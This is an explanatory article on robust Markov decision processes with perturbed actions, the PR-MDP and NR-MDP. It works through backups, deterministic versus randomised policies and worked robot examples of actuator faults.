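# Robust Markov decision processes with perturbed actions: the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP

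## The gap between the action chosen and the action executed

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller observes the state of a system, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that earn more. The standard theory assumes that the system carries out exactly the action picked, which is often false on a machine with real motors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) introduced two mathematical models for choosing actions well despite this gap, the probabilistic and the noisy action robust Markov decision process (PR-MDP and NR-MDP). Each gives an imaginary adversary a limited share of control over the action the machine executes. The goal is to find the policy, the rule that links states to actions, that performs best when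 the adversary uses its share to do the most damage.

A robot with a weak motor applies less torque than its controller commands, and this gap can make it fail. In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) simulated a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, carrying a robotic arm. They cut one leg motor at a time to 10% of the commanded torque while the robot walked at 0.4 metres per second and reached for targets. Robo-Duet, a controller for such robots that is not designed to handle faults, failed immediately when the front-left knee was weak, but survived 59.4% of trials when the front-left hip was equally weak. The team's controller, which was trained on weakened motors and estimates which joint is faulty, survived 84.5% of trials with the weak knee.

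The failure is partly mechanical. Controllers of this kind output a target angle for each joint fifty times a second, and a low-level loop converts the difference between the target and actual angles into torque. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) sets the loop's gain at 300 newton-metres per radian on Kyon, a 68 kg quadruped. Ignoring damping, the loop commands 30 newton-metres when a joint sags 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) below its target. If the motor's effectiveness, the fraction of the commanded torque it delivers, falls to 0.1, the same sag produces only 3 newton-metres. The joint would have to sag 1 radian (57 degrees) to produce 30 again, and by then the leg would have folded.

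A policy could in principle compensate by setting a more distant target, but it never learned to, because a given target produced the same force in every training episode. Once the body tilts, the policy is also in states that were absent from training, where its outputs are little better than guesses. Gravina et al. found that knee faults were generally the hardest to handle. Their fault-trained policy often responded to a dead knee by switching to a three-legged gait, which small corrections to the original gait would not have produced.

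Healthy motors have the same problem in milder form. Simulators tend to model an actuator as a perfect source of torque, but *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) explains that the torque a real one delivers depends on voltage, current and heat limits and on command delays. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) defines the mismatch as the real joint's response divided by the simulated one, minus one. Errors in inertia and damping affect that ratio, while friction and external load are added as disturbances. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), a robot commanded to accelerate to 4 metres per second ran a policy trained without a fitted model of the machine. Its knee commands and torques drifted away from the simulated ones, and its performance clearly suffered. Roboticists call this mismatch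 the actuation gap, the term used in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025).

One can narrow the gap with a better simulator, or let the controller estimate the fault as it runs. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, took the second route, modelling the executed action as the command multiplied, joint by joint, by a health value between 0 and 1. On the simulated two-legged robot Cassie, walking on flat ground with degraded joints, an ordinary policy scored an average return of 14.89. Training on random degradation raised this only to 16.86; adding a health estimate raised it to 52.14. The PR-MDP and the NR-MDP contain no such estimate. They are for the designer who wants one policy that holds up without a diagnosis, and the Cassie numbers suggest that doing without one can be expensive. (Random degradation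 is not a worst-case adversary, so the comparison is only indirect.)

### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′ given the present state s and action a, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

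In this example, a walking robot is either upright or fallen. While upright, it can stride, which earns a reward of 2 per step but carries a 10% chance of a fall, or shuffle, which earns 1 and is safe. A fallen robot stays down and earns nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy π says what to do in each state. "Always stride" is a deterministic policy; "stride with probability 0.7, otherwise shuffle" is a randomised one. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average from a given starting state:

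v^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

Always shuffling has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value of always striding satisfies v = 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v, where the first 0.9 is the discount and the second is the probability of staying upright, so v ≈ 10.53. Striding therefore has a slightly higher value when the robot works properly.

The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and following π afterwards. For the striding policy, one shuffle followed by strides gives 1 + 0.9 × 10.53 ≈ 10.47, slightly less than the 10.53 from always striding. Many learning algorithms estimate Q and shift the policy towards whichever action has the higher estimated value.

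The basic step for computing optimal values is the Bellman backup. It takes any guess v and replaces it with the best immediate reward plus discounted guess:

(Tv)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

If the initial guess for the value of the upright state is zero, successive backups give 2, 3.62 and 4.93, and the values continue to rise towards 10.53. They converge because the backup is a contraction, which means that applying it to two different guesses shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor γ. Repeated backups therefore converge to the same answer from every starting guess. Much of the theory of robust control in MDPs consists of checking whether the backup is still a contraction when it includes an adversary.

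### Wrong models and opponents

Suppose now that the robot's knee may be weak, and that a weak knee raises the risk of a fall while striding from 10% to 20%. The value of striding drops to 2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 7.14. Shuffling is still worth 10. A designer who does not know the state of the knee can write down an uncertainty set U, here all models with a fall risk between 10% and 20%, and look for the policy with the best worst case:

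max over π of min over (P, r) in U of E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

This is a robust MDP, and its solution here is to shuffle, which has a robust value of 10. If the knee turns out to be sound, shuffling gives up 0.53, about 5% of the nominal performance.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, attached a set of possible transition distributions to each state and action, and proved that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming carry over when the sets are rectangular (roughly, the worst case in one state does not limit the worst case in another). The theory does not supply these sets. In the toy example the set is one interval, but for a twelve-jointed robot with continuous states, someone would have to specify the plausible errors in the transition law at every state. Tessler and colleagues took a different approach partly because such sets are difficult to obtain and partly because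 the tabular methods did not obviously extend to neural networks.

Worst cases can also come from an opponent. In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, both players observe the state and each picks an action. The two actions together determine the reward and affect the next state, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose that at every step a robot must brace to the left or right just as an opponent pushes from one side. The robot earns 1 for bracing towards the push and −1 for bracing away from it, and γ is still 0.9. If the robot's choice is fixed, the opponent can push from the other side every time, which gives the robot a value of −10. If the robot chooses by coin toss, its expected value is 0 whatever the opponent does.

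If the opponent tosses a coin too, the two policies are in equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. If π̄ denotes the adversary's policy and stars mark the equilibrium policies, then v^(π, π̄*) ≤ v* ≤ v^(π*, π̄) for every π and π̄. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work and its later extensions established that, under suitable conditions, the max-min and min-max of such games are equal, so each game has a well-defined value. Achieving this equality may require randomised policies, as the bracing game shows. The NR-MDP sometimes has no deterministic optimal policy, whereas the PR-MDP always has one.

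### How the opponent reached the action channel

The idea of treating disturbance as an opponent comes from control engineering. H-infinity control, which emerged in the 1980s, starts from a disturbance signal w and an error signal z that should stay small. The designer seeks a controller for which the total squared error never exceeds g² times the total squared disturbance, for any disturbance at all (the literature writes γ for g, which here would clash with the discount). This amounts to a game over the quantity

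∫ (zᵀz − g² wᵀw) dt

in which the controller minimises and the disturbance maximises. The term g² wᵀw is the price the opponent pays for pushing hard. A controller that meets the bound also keeps the system stable under any stable modelling error whose own amplification is below 1/g. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review of the field, traces this link between control and games in detail.

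Morimoto and Doya (2005), in a paper also titled *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied the game to learning. They used an opponent instead of random noise because errors from a wrong model are correlated and do not average out. A pendulum heavier than expected, for example, pulls the same way each time it leans. So beside the actor, which picks the control, they trained a "disturber" that picks the worst interference, and they added a bonus to the reward for withstanding large disturbances. If this bonus is too small, the game has no suitable solution. The conference version reports a test in which two simulated controllers learned to swing up a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. When the mass was raised to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3, only the robust controller still succeeded. On the original pendulum, the standard controller needed fewer swings, so robustness again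 reduced performance when the model was accurate.

A single pendulum is weak evidence, and tests on larger bodies came with neural networks. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained an agent and an adversary in turn, each for a number of rounds while the other stayed fixed. The adversary applied forces at chosen points, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or the torso and both feet of a running "half-cheetah". Over 50 training runs per task, the adversarially trained policies earned a higher average reward on four simulated bodies than policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary, even when nothing disturbed them at test time.

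Pinto's team rejected what they called the "naive" design, in which the adversary shares the agent's action space, like a driving instructor and a student fighting over a dual-control car. They preferred an adversary that targets the body's weak points and has powers the agent lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction of the floor. Two years later, Tessler and colleagues chose the shared action space. They objected that RARL, the Pinto team's method, requires access to the simulator and control over it, and has no theoretical guarantees. An adversary that acts through the agent's own controls can be specified without a list of contact points or a range of masses. Its only parameter is the perturbation strength α, between 0 and 1, which implicitly defines the uncertainty set.

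In the PR-MDP, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step. In the NR-MDP, the executed action is always a blend, (1 − α) times the agent's action plus α times the adversary's. Tessler's team had a sudden push in mind for the first model and, for the second, a constant opposing force or a robot whose mass differs from its mass in training, since extra weight acts much like a force against the motion. In both models, the disturbance comes after the decision, and the agent sees the true state and reward. Other work studies disturbances to observations or rewards, which corrupt the information the agent uses to decide or learn.

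Pinto's objection applies to describing disturbances with a single number, α, because an adversary confined to the action channel can do only what the robot's own actuators could do. A shove to the torso or ice underfoot may have no equivalent among the torques of twelve leg joints, so describing such events through α is an analogy that can be good or poor. Tessler's team conceded that their approach cannot cover every kind of worst case. The analogy is closest for faults in the actuator itself, like the Go2's knee, but even there the adversary exaggerates the fault, since it chooses the most harmful moment and direction, while a worn motor simply delivers too little torque.

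## Modelling occasional loss of control: the PR-MDP

At every step of a PR-MDP, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. Tessler and colleagues define the model by mixing the two policies:

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s)

Suppose that in some state the agent always picks "lower the arm", the adversary always picks "let go", and α is 0.1. The machine then lowers the arm with probability 0.9 and lets go with probability 0.1, and it never does anything in between. The model also fits systems without motors. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of medical advice, where the patient may refuse a drug, forget to take it or take too much.

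The robust value of a policy is its expected discounted return against the worst adversary policy:

v_α^π(s) = min over π̄ of E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ], with each aₜ drawn from π_mix

An optimal robust policy maximises this value. At α = 0 the problem is an ordinary MDP, and at α = 1 the agent has no influence.

Liu and colleagues describe the adversary as taking over with probability "at most" α. This is equivalent to probability exactly α, because an adversary that copies the agent's action has the same effect as one that doesn't interfere. The robust value is therefore a lower bound on the policy's average return. A policy with a robust value of 5 at α = 0.1 earns at least 5 on average if the slips are random, if they happen 3% of the time, or if they happen only on wet floors. The bound holds as long as the chance of a slip never exceeds α at any step, whatever has happened before.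 A motor that breaks and stays broken violates this condition, since after the first slip the next is almost certain.

### Deriving the backup

To find the best policy, Tessler and colleagues turn the problem into a zero-sum Markov game with the same states. The agent picks a, the adversary picks b, and the rewards and transitions average over the two possible outcomes:

r_α(s, a, b) = (1 − α) r(s, a) + α r(s, b)

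P_α(s′ | s, a, b) = (1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α P(s′ | s, b)

A pair of policies has the same value in this game as their mixture has in the original MDP, so solving one problem solves the other. The theory assumes finitely many states, a closed and bounded set of actions, and rewards and transitions that vary continuously with the action. These assumptions ensure that every state has a best and a worst action.

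Let v be any guess at the values, and let q(s, a) be the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

If the players draw their actions from probability distributions μ and ν, the backup for the game is

(T_α v)(s) = max over μ of min over ν of { (1 − α) E[q(s, a)] + α E[q(s, b)] }

where a comes from μ and b from ν. The first term contains only the agent's distribution and the second only the adversary's, so each player can optimise its own term and ignore the other. An average of q-values cannot exceed the largest of them or fall below the smallest, and the backup becomes

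(T_α v)(s) = (1 − α) maxₐ q(s, a) + α min_b q(s, b)

(The appendix to Tessler and colleagues' paper omits γ where it states this split. The discount belongs in both terms.)

The backup is still a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most 1 in every state, the q-values they produce differ by at most γ. The largest q-values, the smallest ones and any weighted average of the two then also differ by at most γ. Repeated backups therefore converge to a single answer, the optimal robust value v*_α. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, arrived at the same backup while studying a different problem, that of attacks on and failures in systems such as power grids and traffic networks. Liu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, working backwards from the last step.

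Rearranging the backup gives a useful way to read it:

(T_α v)(s) = maxₐ q(s, a) − α [ maxₐ q(s, a) − min_b q(s, b) ]

The first term is the ordinary Bellman backup. The second is a penalty for being in state s, equal to α times the difference in value between the machine's best and worst actions there. The penalty is larger at the edge of a cliff than in the middle of a field, because a wrong step at the edge does more harm.

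### Why the agent does not need to randomise

The robot that had to brace against an opponent's push needed a coin toss because its reward depended on whether its side matched the opponent's. In a PR-MDP, the machine executes only one of the two players' actions, so whether they match doesn't matter. Suppose q is 10 for "left" and 4 for "right" in some state, and α is 0.1. If the agent picks left, it expects 10 when the adversary also picks left and 9.4 when the adversary picks right. If the agent picks right, it expects 4.6 and 4. Left is better for the agent by 5.4 whatever the adversary picks, and the adversary takes away 0.6 by picking right whatever the agent picks. Neither player therefore gains by hiding its choice, and an agent that tossed a coin would pick the worse action half the time.

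It also makes no difference who commits first. For a sum of one function of μ and another function of ν, maximising and minimising in either order gives the same value, because each choice affects only its own term. The equality therefore doesn't require the minimax theorem and randomised policies that most games need.

The argument extends from a single step to a whole run in which the agent always takes the action with the highest q computed from v*_α and the adversary always takes the one with the lowest. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Since v*_α satisfies the Bellman equation of that MDP, no other adversary policy can lower the agent's return. By the same reasoning, no other agent policy can raise it when the adversary's policy is fixed. A PR-MDP therefore has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the present state, and max-min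 equals min-max even if both players use only deterministic policies (Tessler and colleagues, Proposition 1).

The PR-MDP is closely related to games like chess, where only one player moves at a time. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes games in which each state belongs to exactly one player. With discounting and closed, bounded action sets, both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and need no memory. A PR-MDP becomes such a game if chance first picks who has control, which splits each state into two copies, one where the agent has control and one where the adversary does. In the original PR-MDP, the agent does not see who has control before it acts, but this does not hurt it, because its choice counts only when it has control. For the same reason, an adversary that remembers the past or watches the agent's choice can do no extra damage.

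A deterministic policy has practical advantages. As Grand-Clément points out, randomising treatments would be hard to explain to a doctor. Many algorithms for continuous control also train a network that outputs a single action for each state, and in the PR-MDP this restriction does not, in principle, lower the best achievable value. The split also simplifies policy iteration because the adversary's update becomes a one-player problem.

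### What the adversary changes

The optimal robust policy picks, in each state,

π*(s) ∈ argmaxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v*_α(s′) ]

This is the ordinary greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest q. The factor (1 − α) drops out because it multiplies every option equally, so α affects the choice only through v*_α, a more pessimistic estimate of what each next state is worth. The agent cannot offset a slip in the present step, because a slip discards its command entirely, but it can steer towards states where a later slip would do less harm. In a task that ends after one action, the robust choice is the same as the nominal one for every α below 1.

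A delivery robot choosing between two routes shows the effect. The route along a ledge takes 3 moves, the inland route takes 5, and each move costs 1. At every point on either route, the robot has four possible moves. On the ledge, one advances it, one sends it over the edge, and two leave it in place. A fall costs an extra 20 and ends the run. Inland, one move advances it and three leave it in place. Slips can happen on any move, but not in the choice of route. Discounting is unnecessary because every run ends eventually. Since the numbers are costs, the agent minimises and the adversary maximises.

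With α = 0.1, the backup starts from the last point on the ledge. Advancing from there costs 1 and falling costs 21, so the expected cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3. One move earlier it is 0.9 × (1 + 3) + 0.1 × 21 = 5.7, and at the start of the ledge it is 0.9 × (1 + 5.7) + 0.1 × 21 = 8.13. Inland, the worst the adversary can do is waste a move. Each advance then takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, and the whole route costs 5.56. The general formulas, with p = 1 − α, are

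ledge: (1 + 20α)(1 + p + p²)

inland: 5 / (1 − α)

In the first formula, 1 + 20α is the expected cost of each attempted move, and p and p² are the chances of surviving to make the second and third moves. Without slips, the ledge route costs 3 and the inland route costs 5. The two costs are equal when α is just above 0.04, or about one hostile slip in 25 moves. For larger α, the robust choice is the inland route.

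A robot forced onto the ledge would keep advancing, as it would without an adversary, because that is still the best move from every point on the ledge. The adversary changes only the decision at the fork, where the robot compares 8.13 with 5.56 instead of 3 with 5.

However, pessimism does not always produce caution. The walking robot in the earlier example can stride, at some risk of a fall, or shuffle safely. If those are its only actions, the worst an adversary can do is make it shuffle, which at α = 0.1 lowers the optimal value only from 10.53 to 10.50. Suppose the robot can also dive to the floor, which earns nothing and leaves it down for good. The value then drops to 6.64, because the adversary would choose to dive even though the agent never would.

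If the reward for striding is lowered from 2 to 1.85, shuffling is the better policy without an adversary, worth 10 against 9.74. At α = 0.1, striding is better, worth 6.14 against 4.74. The switch to the riskier gait comes at an α of only about 0.006. The delivery robot could leave the dangerous place, but the walking robot can dive from any upright position. Shuffling protects future rewards, which are worth less to a robot that will probably end up on the floor soon anyway. A designer who expects a PR-MDP to produce careful behaviour should therefore check which actions the adversary can use, and whether the agent can get away from the states where they do harm.

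### Hostile slips and random slips

Few real slips pick the most harmful action every time. Suppose that when the delivery robot slips, it makes one of its four moves at random. On the ledge, a quarter of the slips are now falls, a quarter happen to advance the robot, and half waste a move. If C is the expected cost from one point on the ledge and C′ the cost from the next, then

C = 1 + 5α + (α/2) C + (1 − 3α/4) C′

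The term 5α is the cost of 20 multiplied by the α/4 chance of a fall. The expected cost of the inland route is 5 / (1 − 3α/4). The table gives the expected cost of each route under the two assumptions.

| α | Ledge, hostile slips | Inland, hostile slips | Ledge, random slips | Inland, random slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 4.12 | 5.10 | 3.32 | 5.08 |
| 0.05 | 5.71 | 5.26 | 3.80 | 5.19 |
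| 0.1 | 8.13 | 5.56 | 4.61 | 5.41 |
| 0.2 | 12.20 | 6.25 | 6.30 | 5.88 |

With random slips, the inland route has the lower cost only once α reaches about 0.165, roughly four times the threshold for hostile slips. Between the two thresholds, a designer who wrongly assumes hostile slips sends the robot inland when the ledge has the lower cost. This mistake is worst just above the lower threshold, where it raises the cost from 3.65 to 5.16, or 41%. At α = 0.1 the increase is 17%. The opposite mistake can be worse. A designer who assumes random slips at α = 0.1 keeps the robot on the ledge, and if the slips are hostile, the cost is 8.13 instead of 5.56, or 46% more.

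The model with random slips has its own literature. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, studied the mixture (1 − α)π + απ₀, where π₀ is any fixed policy. Their concern was exploration. A learning agent often takes a random action on purpose, say 10% of the time, to find out what happens, and a path that hugs a cliff is a poor choice for an agent that does this. If π₀ picks uniformly among all actions, the mixture describes such an agent exactly. Because π₀ never reacts to the agent, no game remains. The problem is an ordinary MDP with averaged rewards and transitions, and its backup replaces the minimum in the PR-MDP with an average over π₀:

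(1 − α) maxₐ q(s, a) + α E[q(s, b)], with b drawn from π₀

The best policy is again greedy with respect to the value of the mixture, so random slips also affect the agent's choices only by changing its estimate of future reward.

Shani and colleagues also bound how much slips can lower the optimal value. Let L be the largest loss, over all states, from taking one action chosen by π₀ and then acting optimally without slips. Slips at rate α lower the optimal value by at most αL / (1 − γ). The same argument covers the PR-MDP if L is the loss from one worst-case action. For the walking robot with the original reward of 2, the bound at α = 0.1 is 0.05 when it can only stride or shuffle, and the true loss is 0.03. When it can also dive, the bound is 10.53 and the true loss is 3.89. The bound is loose in the second case, but it shows that the states to worry about are those where a single wrong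 action loses a lot of reward.

Klima and colleagues compared random and hostile slips by training agents in grid worlds where each move earned a reward of −1 and a step into a hazard earned −100 and sent the agent back to the start. Average returns were highest with no slips, lower with 10% random actions and lowest with 10% hostile ones. In one of these worlds, one controller moved a robot vertically and another moved it horizontally past puddles, and an attack took over one of the controllers. The learned path moved further from the puddles as the assumed α rose. Even at α = 0.001 the agent left more room than on the ordinary path, because any positive α is enough to favour a safer path that is no longer.

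Assuming an adversary helped less in the second world, a walk beside a cliff. SARSA and Expected SARSA, standard algorithms with no adversary, did about as well over part of the range of attack rates. Both learn the value of the policy they follow, including its random exploratory moves, and Shani and colleagues credit this for their good results beside cliffs during training. In Klima and colleagues' tests, these agents had probably already learned to keep away from the edge through 10% exploration. Klima and colleagues point to the small number of safe paths in that grid as an explanation. Agents trained for α = 0.1 also beat the standard algorithms in most tests at other attack rates, so a rough guess at α was good enough in these small worlds.

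The backup can also combine the two assumptions. Klima and colleagues allow any number of policies to take control, each with its own probability, which may depend on the state. For example, a designer could assume that a random action replaces the agent's 8% of the time and a hostile one 2% of the time. The agent's own term in the backup is still separate from the others, so a deterministic policy is still optimal.

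Shani and colleagues also proved that if a policy is optimal for slips from π₀ at rate α, its value does not fall in any state when the slips become rarer or stop. This matters when a policy is trained for more slips than will occur in use. The result depends on slips replacing the agent's action. If random noise is added to the action instead, a policy tuned to the noise can do worse once the noise is gone. For example, an action might be a single number that earns a reward only when it is very close to −0.5 or +0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best aim is 0, halfway between the targets, because the noise then moves the action onto one of them most often. Without the noise, a policy that aims at 0 never earns the reward.

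## Modelling constant distortion of the action: the NR-MDP

A dragging gearbox or an unexpectedly heavy load interferes with every action a robot takes, so the occasional slips of the PR-MDP describe it poorly. In an NR-MDP, the agent picks an action a, the adversary picks ā, and the machine always executes a blend of the two:

executed action = (1 − α) a + α ā

Suppose the agent commands a torque of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the adversary picks −1, and α is 0.1. In an NR-MDP, the motor delivers 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35. In a PR-MDP with the same choices, it would deliver 0.5 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The average is also 0.35, but the errors are rare and large.

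The action set must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two allowed actions is also allowed. Torques and steering angles within fixed limits meet this condition. A set containing only "lower the arm" and "let go" does not, because no action in it is a mixture of the two. The model is therefore meant for continuous actions, though they need not be a machine's. *Neetyabhas* (2026), a framework for simulating public policy, uses the NR-MDP to model people who act against a policymaker's directive, such as lockdown violators, and interprets α as the percentage of adversarial actions.

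The model leaves out the external forces used in RARL. It also leaves out changes in what a robot sees, such as different lighting, as Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*.

The robust value is defined as before. If the policies are randomised, each player draws its action independently, knowing the state but not the other's draw. This can change the value of the game in the NR-MDP, although it made no difference in the PR-MDP.

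### Why the backup no longer splits

The NR-MDP is also a zero-sum Markov game, with rewards and transitions

r_α(s, a, b) = r(s, (1 − α) a + α b)

P_α(s′ | s, a, b) = P(s′ | s, (1 − α) a + α b)

where b again stands for the adversary's action. The PR-MDP averages the rewards of two actions, whereas the NR-MDP takes the reward of one averaged action. With q(s, a) defined as before, the backup is

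(T_α v)(s) = max over μ of min over ν of E[ q(s, (1 − α) a + α b) ]

The NR-MDP backup is still a contraction, and the maximum and minimum can still be swapped if both players may randomise. But q now depends on a blend of a and b, so in general neither player can choose its best action without considering the other's. If q is affine in the action, however, the q of the blended action equals the same blend of q(a) and q(b), and the backup is the same as in the PR-MDP.

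Tessler and colleagues use a one-state example to show the effect of curvature. The action lies between −1 and 1, and the reward is the square of the executed action, so it is highest at −1 and 1. The table gives the reward at α = 0.2 when each player has only three actions.

| Agent's action | Adversary picks −1 | Adversary picks 0 | Adversary picks 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
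| 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Switching from −1 to 1 lowers the agent's reward by 0.64 in the left column, leaves it unchanged in the middle column and raises it by 0.64 in the right column, so which action is better depends on the adversary. In a PR-MDP with the same reward, the rows for −1 and 1 would be identical, and both would exceed the row for 0 by 0.8 in every column.

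The best policy for such a table assigns probabilities to the rows so that the smallest column average is as large as possible. Finding these probabilities means solving a linear program. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes minimax-Q, a 1994 learning algorithm that solves one such program at each update, and notes that the resulting policy is generally randomised. The tables soon become unmanageable as the number of actions grows. A robot with twelve joints and three torque levels per joint has 531,441 actions, so its table for a single state would have about 280 billion entries.

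### What the coin hides

In the continuous version of the example, the executed action is 0.8a + 0.2b. If the agent always picks 1, the adversary picks −1 and the reward is 0.6² = 0.36. Always picking −1 also gives 0.36, and any action in between gives less. For any a between −0.25 and 0.25, the adversary can make the executed action zero. The best deterministic policy therefore guarantees a reward of 0.36.

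Now let the agent toss a fair coin between −1 and 1 at every step. For any b, its expected reward is

½ (0.8 + 0.2b)² + ½ (−0.8 + 0.2b)² = 0.64 + 0.04b²

The two cross terms, +0.32b and −0.32b, cancel. To do real damage the adversary has to push against the agent's action, and the coin hides which direction that is. A push in either direction is now as likely to help as to hurt, and because the reward is a square, it helps by more than it hurts. The adversary does best with b = 0, which leaves the motor delivering 80% of each command and the agent earning 0.64. (The printed proof has α²b where it needs α²b². With α²b, the adversary could pick −1 and lower the result to 0.60, which contradicts the proof's own conclusion.)

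If the adversary commits to b = 0, the agent earns at most 0.8² = 0.64 whatever it does. So no policy can guarantee more than 0.64, which is also the min-max value. With a discount factor of 0.9, flipping the coin guarantees an expected discounted return of 6.4 over a whole run, while the best deterministic policy guarantees 3.6. Some NR-MDPs therefore have no deterministic optimal policy, and max-min can differ from min-max when both players must use deterministic policies (Proposition 4 in Tessler and colleagues' paper).

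For α up to 0.5, the deterministic policy guarantees (1 − 2α)² and the coin flip guarantees (1 − α)². In the corresponding PR-MDP, the agent can guarantee 1 − α, because it earns 1 when it has control and the adversary can hold the reward at 0 otherwise.

| α | NR-MDP, deterministic | NR-MDP, coin toss | PR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
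| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The same α can therefore stand for very different amounts of damage in the two models.

Randomisation can also help in decisions that have no time steps. In *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019) studied people who don't know the true probabilities and want protection against the worst case. For a broad class of cautious criteria, they could construct a problem in which a random decision strictly beats every deterministic one. Their result assumes a random device independent of everything uncertain in the problem, much as the agent's coin must be independent of the adversary's choice.

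Choosing by coin gives up reward when the disturbance is harmless or predictable. Against a steady push of b = 1, it earns 0.68 per step, while always picking 1 would earn the full 1.00. The survey makes the same criticism of minimax-Q, which keeps playing the equilibrium strategy even against an opponent it could exploit.

In many tasks the agent does not need to randomise. Suppose a robot pushes a box towards the edge of a table. The reward equals the executed force up to 0.7, then falls by 1 for every further 0.1 because the box may drop. Without an adversary the best command is 0.7. At α = 0.1 the adversary can turn that command into any force from 0.53 to 0.73, and at 0.73 the reward is only 0.4. A command of 0.687 produces forces from 0.518 to 0.718 and guarantees a reward of 0.518. Randomising cannot improve on this because the reward is concave (its slope never increases). For every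 b, the average of several commands therefore earns at least as much as a random draw from them earns in expectation. The same holds in any state where q is concave in the action.

The box also shows how the agent in an NR-MDP can respond to distortion in the present step. Part of its command is always executed, so it can choose a command that leaves a margin for the distortion. In a PR-MDP, the robust command for this one-step task would still be 0.7.

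### Who moves first

The coin works only if the adversary cannot see how it landed. Suppose it can. Whichever side comes up, the adversary pushes the other way and the reward is 0.36. A randomised policy now guarantees an average of what its separate actions guarantee, which cannot exceed the best of them. The backup becomes

(T_α v)(s) = maxₐ min_b q(s, (1 − α) a + α b)

and a deterministic policy is optimal. Proposition 4 therefore depends on an assumption about timing as well as on the blend.

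Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, call this assumption the order of play and show that it can change the optimal value in robust models where the agent sees only part of the state. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a shop that orders stock and then meets uncertain demand. If the adversary sees the order, it can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. Customers presumably cannot do this, so Wang's team let the adversary choose demand based on the stock level but not on the order, a restriction they express through rectangularity.

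For a robot, whether to model the adversary as seeing the robot's random draw depends on the disturbance. Wind, a slope or a shove from a passer-by doesn't depend on the draw, so it is reasonable to assume the adversary can't see it. Friction opposes the joint's motion, so its direction depends on the action, like the response of an adversary that moves second. An attacker who can read the commands on their way to the motor also moves second. The lockdown violators in *Neetyabhas* usually do too, because they know which rule they are breaking, although the definition the paper borrows has both sides draw independently.

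Choosing the action by coin flip may be useless on a real machine, even against wind. The one-state example rewards force in either direction and doesn't penalize switching. A leg that chose between full forward and full reverse torque fifty times a second would mostly shake. The agent could keep the same direction for longer, but an adversary that remembers past actions would know the direction after one step.

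A designer who is unsure about the timing can rely on the lower figure, 0.36, which holds under either order. In this example the coin also guarantees 0.36 if the adversary sees it, because both sides are equally good. If one side were worse, tossing a coin the adversary could see would guarantee less than always picking the better side.

Published methods are not always consistent about the order of moves. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a disturbance that is added to the action. In its equations the adversary picks the disturbance before the agent's action is drawn, but its algorithm for randomised policies computes the worst disturbance separately for each sampled action, as if the adversary had seen it. Kamalaruban and colleagues consider only simultaneous moves, and take Proposition 4 to mean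 that training deterministic policies for the NR-MDP is strictly suboptimal, a conclusion that does not apply to an adversary that moves second. They leave open whether a randomised equilibrium is a better goal in itself, and recommend their method because it makes training more stable. Tessler and colleagues trained deterministic networks for both models despite their own proposition.

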